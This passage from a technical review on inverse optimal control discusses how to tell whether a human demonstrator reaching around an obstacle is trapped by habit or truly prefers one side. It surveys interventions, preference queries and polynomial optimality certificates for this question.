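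Lee and colleagues separate the two influences by training their network to predict the lowest-cost combination instead of the one the vehicle followed, and applying the persistence rule afterwards. The resulting controller reached 93% of the original program's success rate in 100 simulated runs, while planning for at most two combinations at each step. This training is possible only because the program records the cost of every alternative. A human demonstrator shows only the chosen route, which already reflects both preference and persistence.

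### What a free route model gives up

A free route model can fit any choice of side, so the choice provides no evidence about the cost. Apart from the Gaussian approximation, inferring the cost with such a mixture is the same as using the local likelihood, so here too the inferred cost leaves out a real preference for one side.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A robot can use both parts of the mixture to predict where a pedestrian will go, without an explanation of why people keep to one side. Kretzschmar and colleagues include the side feature partly to learn cultural conventions, which a robot should usually follow whatever their origin.

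Whether the demonstrator chose a side out of preference or habit matters more when the robot is supposed to do what the demonstrator wanted. If the robot uses only the movement cost, it ignores real preferences for a side, but if it uses the route model as well, it also copies habits. One of Byravan and colleagues' tasks was to approach an object from a specified side, so a robot that treated the side as a habit would have failed.

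A more restricted route model could keep some of this information. For example, it might include the full difference in movement cost and a term for the previous choice, to model hysteresis, but no free constant. A steady dislike of the left would then have to appear in the cost. However, people with a steady preference also repeat their choices, so the term for the previous choice can absorb part of the preference unless the demonstrations include scenes in which the preference and the previous choice predict different sides.

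## Telling a trapped demonstrator from one who prefers the longer route

A model with a free route term can reproduce a person's choice of side without explaining it. In the two-route example, someone who reaches round the right may care only about length and be trapped on a route that costs 3 more than the left one. Alternatively, the person may also dislike passing on the left. If that dislike adds 6 to the cost of every path on the left, the right route costs 3 less.

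Neither the local likelihood nor a count of their choices can distinguish these two people. The person who dislikes the left goes right in 95% of trials, and a strong enough habit produces the same percentage.

### Changing the scene

An experimenter can test for a trapped demonstrator by moving the obstacle, changing the starting habit, allowing more time or forcing a trial on the other side. The predicted response depends on what keeps the demonstrator on the longer route. Some people may repeat earlier choices, while others may only make small improvements to their last path.

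| Intervention | Repeats earlier choices | Only improves the last path | Dislikes the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle moves slowly, once in each direction | Switches late in both directions | Keeps the old side until its valley disappears | Switches at the same position in both directions |
| Right side closed for many trials, then reopened | Stays on the left | Stays on the left | Returns to the right |
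| Longer wait before each reach | Goes left more often | No change | No change |
| One forced trial on the left | May return to the right | Stays on the left | Returns to the right |

Moving the obstacle once is not enough, because everybody in the table keeps going right if the move makes the right side shorter. Moving it slowly in each direction reveals more, and can measure a mixture of habit and preference. Let D be the extra length of the right route. Suppose the log odds of going right are v − 10D + h after a run of trials on the right and v − 10D − h after a run on the left, where v is the dislike of the left and h is the strength of the habit. The person is equally likely to go either way at D = (v + h)/10 after a run on the right and at D = (v − h)/10 after a run on the left. The midpoint of these two values is v/10, and half the gap between them is h/10. Someone who switches to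 the left when the right route is 0.5 longer, and back when it is 0.1 longer, has v = 3 and h = 2. This calculation assumes that the habit is equally strong on both sides.

Closing the right side for a while builds a habit on the left more quickly. The first choice after the right side reopens is the most informative, because every further trial strengthens any habit the person has. Repeating the whole block or testing more people is therefore better than recording a long run of choices after a single block.

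The effect of waiting is harder to interpret. Enforced waiting removed most of the persistence in the moving-obstacle task, so a person who switches to the left after a longer wait probably did not dislike the left much. A person who stays on the right may dislike the left or may be improving the old path in small steps.

A single forced trial can also mislead. In the model that Warburton and colleagues fitted, it takes two successes on the left to outweigh a long run on the right, so after one forced success on the left, a person with a habit could return to the right and appear to prefer it. Some people in the wrist-shaking task even returned to a remembered solution that took more effort.

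All four interventions test whether choices depend on the past, but choices would also depend on the past if people were avoiding the effort of making a new plan. A false belief can also look like a habit. Someone may avoid the left because they think their hand might hit a full glass there, then discover during the forced trials that it clears the glass easily. If the experimenter suspects this, the simplest test is to remove the glass and change nothing else.

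### Asking which route the person prefers

The researcher can also show the person the best path on each side and ask which one they would rather take. In the usual model of such answers, the probability of choosing the right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(C_right − C_left)) = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − v)).

This depends on v, which can't be estimated from the local likelihood. If answers follow the model, the trapped demonstrator chooses left 95% of the time and the one who prefers the longer route chooses right 95% of the time, so one answer changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of about 20.

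The researcher can vary the lengths to look for the point at which the person is indifferent. Someone who finds a right path of length 1.6 as good as a left path of length 1.0 dislikes the right path as much as 0.6 units of extra length, which is 6 at a length weight of 10. The indifference point does not depend on how noisy the answers are, which is useful because people may be more or less consistent when they answer questions than when they move.

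*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) says that the two kinds of evidence are usually combined by fitting a reward to the demonstrations and then adjusting it with the answers, and warns that this may lose information found only in the demonstrations. With a trapped demonstrator, we would want to lose the false penalty but keep the length weight.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use the demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights and then refine it with questions. In terms of cost, the initial belief is

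b(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(−β Σ C(τ)),

where P(w) is the belief before any data, the sum runs over the demonstrations and β says how far to trust them. The formula leaves out the partition function, with an odd consequence for the choice of side. If the researcher codes the side as "passes on the left", a demonstration on the right has the value 0 and pushes v in neither direction. If the researcher codes it as "passes on the right", the same demonstration has the value 1 and shifts the belief towards a liking for the right. With Z in place, the coding would make no difference. Like the maximum entropy model, the method also treats repeated demonstrations as independent.

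In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions gave weights as accurate as 20 to 35 questions alone. But in a robot-reaching task, learning was slower after three demonstrations than after one, though still faster than after none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce in this task, and that poor ones concentrate the initial belief on the wrong weights. A trapped person's demonstrations could mislead the learner in the same way.

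They also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal past a block. Each person gave five demonstrations in one condition, and gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions in the other. Participants judged the robot that had asked questions to be better at the task. Learning from demonstrations alone sometimes put far too much weight on avoiding the block, and in a new scene where the block was closer, the robot did not attempt to reach the goal. Many participants struggled to steer the arm, and the training scenes varied little, so trapping may have played no part.

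Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. If a researcher considers the two explanations equally likely, a question about the original paths, 1.0 and 1.3 long, yields 0.72 bits on average out of a possible 1. A question about two equally long paths yields only 0.30 bits on average, because the trapped person would answer at random.

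Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a program that asks about what it could not learn from the demonstrations. It sorts the features into those the person controlled well, those the demonstrations left underspecified and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the estimated weights of the well-controlled features, uses a flat prior for the weights of the underspecified ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the program could ask only a few questions.

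The same division would suit the tabletop, with the length weight coming from the local likelihood and v from the questions. However, the program detects underspecified features from their variance. If the hand passes on the right all twenty times, the side doesn't vary, so the program would probably classify it as well controlled. The researcher would have to mark the side as underspecified manually.

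Merker and colleagues also tell people which features to attend to, which made the learned rewards more accurate in a user study. When there are two routes, this advice could hide whether a person prefers the longer one. Someone who attends only to which side a route takes can show that they dislike the left, but not whether they would accept a 30% longer path to avoid it.

### When stated preferences mislead

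People do not always want a robot to move as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study which suggests that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. Asking people how a robot should reach may therefore reveal little about the cost behind their own reaches, so researchers have to ask about the movement whose cost they want to infer.

People also cannot answer a question if the options look alike to them. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of choosing whether to merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their simulations, wrong answers were less common when people could reply "about equal". In the robot study, one participant found it hard to tell what the pairs of movements were meant to compare.

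A picture shows a route's length more clearly than the effort it takes, and a person may call a route better just because it is familiar. Trying both routes before answering should make the effort easier to judge. But it may also start a new habit, so the order of the routes should vary from person to person.

### Proving that no cheaper route exists

Asking the demonstrator about other paths covers only those the researcher thought to show. If the cost is known, the researcher can sometimes prove that no possible path is much better than the demonstrated one.

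The proof needs a function V that assigns a number to every state, as a cautious guess at the cost still to come. Let ℓ(x, a) be the cost of taking action a in state x, let x′ be the next state, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. The slack of an action is

ψ(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − V(x) + γ E[V(x′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. The condition is that ψ is nowhere negative, for any state or any action, including those on the side of the obstacle that the demonstrator never visited.

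Now add up the discounted slack along a trajectory that starts at x₀. Each V(x′) cancels the −V(x) of the following step, so on average

Σ γᵗ ψ(xₜ, aₜ) = J − V(x₀),

where J is the total discounted cost. Since slack is never negative, J is at least V(x₀) for every way of behaving, and so is the lowest possible cost, J*. It follows that

J − J* ≤ Σ γᵗ ψ(xₜ, aₜ).

The slack along the demonstration is therefore an upper limit on how much the demonstrator could have saved. If the slack is zero, the demonstrator is globally optimal.

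We can treat each route in the example as a single step, so that discounting has no effect, and set V to zero at the target. For a person who cares only about length, the left route costs 10 and the right route costs 13. V can be at most 10 at the start, because a higher value would give the left route negative slack. With V at 10, the slack on the right route is 3, which is what the trapped person could save. With V at 8, the condition still holds, but the limit on that saving rises to 5. For the person who dislikes the left route, it costs 16, so V can rise to 13 and the slack on the right route is zero.

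### Searching for the cost and the certificate together

*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) uses a continuous-time version of this condition when the cost is unknown. Following a method from Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2016), it searches for a cost and a V that minimise the slack along the demonstrations. Both functions are polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, and convex optimisation can find such sums. If the slack along a trajectory is at most ε, and V is between −ε and 0 at the end, the trajectory costs at most 2ε more than the best one.

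They tested the method on four small problems with known solutions, using 500 optimal data points for each. The table gives their results for a linear system with the true cost 2x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + x₂² + u², where x₁ and x₂ describe the state and u is the action.

| Degree of V | Terms allowed in the cost | Smallest ε | Recovered cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State and action | 0.07 | 0.78x₁² + 0.82x₁x₂ + 2.11x₂² + 1.12u² |
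| 10 | State only | 0.31 | 2.67x₁² − 2.31x₁x₂ + 1.33x₂² |
| 10 | State and action | 0.0000045 | 2x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + x₂² + u² |

Rouot and Lasserre suggest that a large ε is a sign that the choice of costs is too narrow. The table supports this, but it also shows that ε can be large because V is too simple. A trapped demonstrator would also make ε large.

A small ε does not guarantee a meaningful cost. In two problems where the aim was to finish as fast as possible, the best action always had length 1. When Rouot and Lasserre allowed the cost to include fourth powers of the action, the program returned (1 − u₁² − u₂²)². This cost is zero for every action of length 1, so it makes every route taken at full speed optimal, including detours.

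In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) extend the approach to movements with random disturbances. They require the slack to add up to at least 1 over all states and actions, which excludes trivial solutions such as a constant cost. They prove that the slack on the demonstrations approaches zero as the amount of data and the degree of the polynomials increase. If only one set of weights fits, up to scale, the estimated weights approach the true ones.

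The proof assumes that the researcher knows the dynamics and the features, that the starting states cover the whole state space, and that the demonstrator is optimal. It also assumes that every action is available in every state and that the states fill a box, so an obstacle would have to be modeled as a penalty in the cost instead of a forbidden region.

Wang and colleagues tested 400 cost functions on a linear system and 100 on a heater that loses warmth by radiation. Errors in the weights were close to zero on the linear system, and on the heater they shrank as the polynomials became more flexible. On an inverted pendulum, about 100 samples reduced the error to roughly 5% with simpler polynomials and 2% with more complex ones, and more data did not help. The pendulum had no random disturbances, which breaks one of the theory's assumptions. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite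 time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) has since extended the theory to systems without random disturbances and to noisy measurements.

### Why minimising the slack does not detect trapping

These programs test for global optimality, but they choose the cost so that the demonstrator passes. In the two-route example with a length weight of 10, the trapped person has a slack of 3 under the true cost. If every trial goes right, any penalty of at least 3 on the left reduces the slack to zero, and the program returns such a penalty. If some trials go left and others right, only a penalty of exactly 3 does so, whatever the proportions. The inferred cost is again shifted from the true one, even though the optimisation is convex and the estimator is consistent for globally optimal demonstrators.

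Kim and colleagues' method keeps every reward under which a demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a declared amount. If the declared amount is 3 and the person always goes right, any v of at least 0 remains possible, which includes both explanations. If the amount is 1, only values of at least 2 remain, which wrongly excludes the trapped person's true cost. Choosing the amount therefore requires knowing beforehand how badly the person might be trapped.

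Other demonstrators can narrow the range. Suppose someone with the same cost function goes left, and their route is known to cost at most 1 more than the best route. Then v can be at most 4, which rules out a dislike of 6. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set still contains the true reward if each demonstrator's declared gap from the best is at least as large as the actual gap.

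### Clearing a demonstrator when the cost is known

The certificate is most useful when the researcher knows the cost independently and only has to find V. Raising V at the starting state as far as the condition allows gives the tightest limit on how much the person could have reduced the cost. If the demonstrated path costs 13 and V reaches 12.5, the person could have reduced the cost by at most 0.5 and is hardly trapped. If V reaches only 8, the person may or may not be trapped, because a more flexible V might reach a higher value. Proving that the person was trapped requires finding a path with a lower cost.

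In practice, problem size is a serious limitation. In 2017, Rouot and Lasserre could handle six or seven variables, counting time, states and actions. An arm with two joints already has seven: two angles, two velocities, two torques and time. The best V for the tabletop would also have a crease where both ways round the obstacle are equally good, and polynomials fit creases poorly. Rouot and Lasserre had a similar difficulty with a problem whose exact V comes to a sharp point. The slack was smaller when they left out data from around that point.

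Researchers also rarely know a person's cost. They could estimate it from reaches without an obstacle, where there is only one local minimum, and then apply it to the scene with the obstacle. But those reaches would not reveal a dislike of passing on the left, so if the slack were large, the person might be trapped or might have that dislike.

### Distance to the nearest global optimum

To check a set of features, Bečanović and colleagues search all nonnegative weights that sum to 1 for the global optimum nearest to the observed movement. This search may stop at one of several local minima and overestimate the distance, so they also use convex optimisation to calculate a lower bound on it. If even this bound exceeds the acceptable error, no weights can make the features fit.

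One test used 100 noisy points in a plane and five quadratic features. The search found the true mean distance of 4.09, and the lower limit was 3.78. Choosing weights by minimising the KKT residual gave a mean distance of 6.98, so a researcher who relied on the residual would have thought the features much worse than they were.

Bečanović and colleagues suggest extending the method to the nearest local optimum by adding a test of curvature. They did not test this extension. It would be valuable for obstacles, because comparing the two distances narrows down the explanations:

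| Distance to nearest global optimum | Distance to nearest local optimum | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Wrong features, or a movement that is not even locally optimal |
| Large | Small | A trapped demonstrator, or a missing preference for one side |
| Small | Small | Some cost built from these features, though not necessarily the true one |

If length is the only feature, a reach round the right falls in the middle row whether the person is trapped or dislikes the left. If a researcher responds by adding the feature "passes on the left", both distances become small. The features then fit the trapped person's movement as well as they fit the other person's, and the warning disappears.
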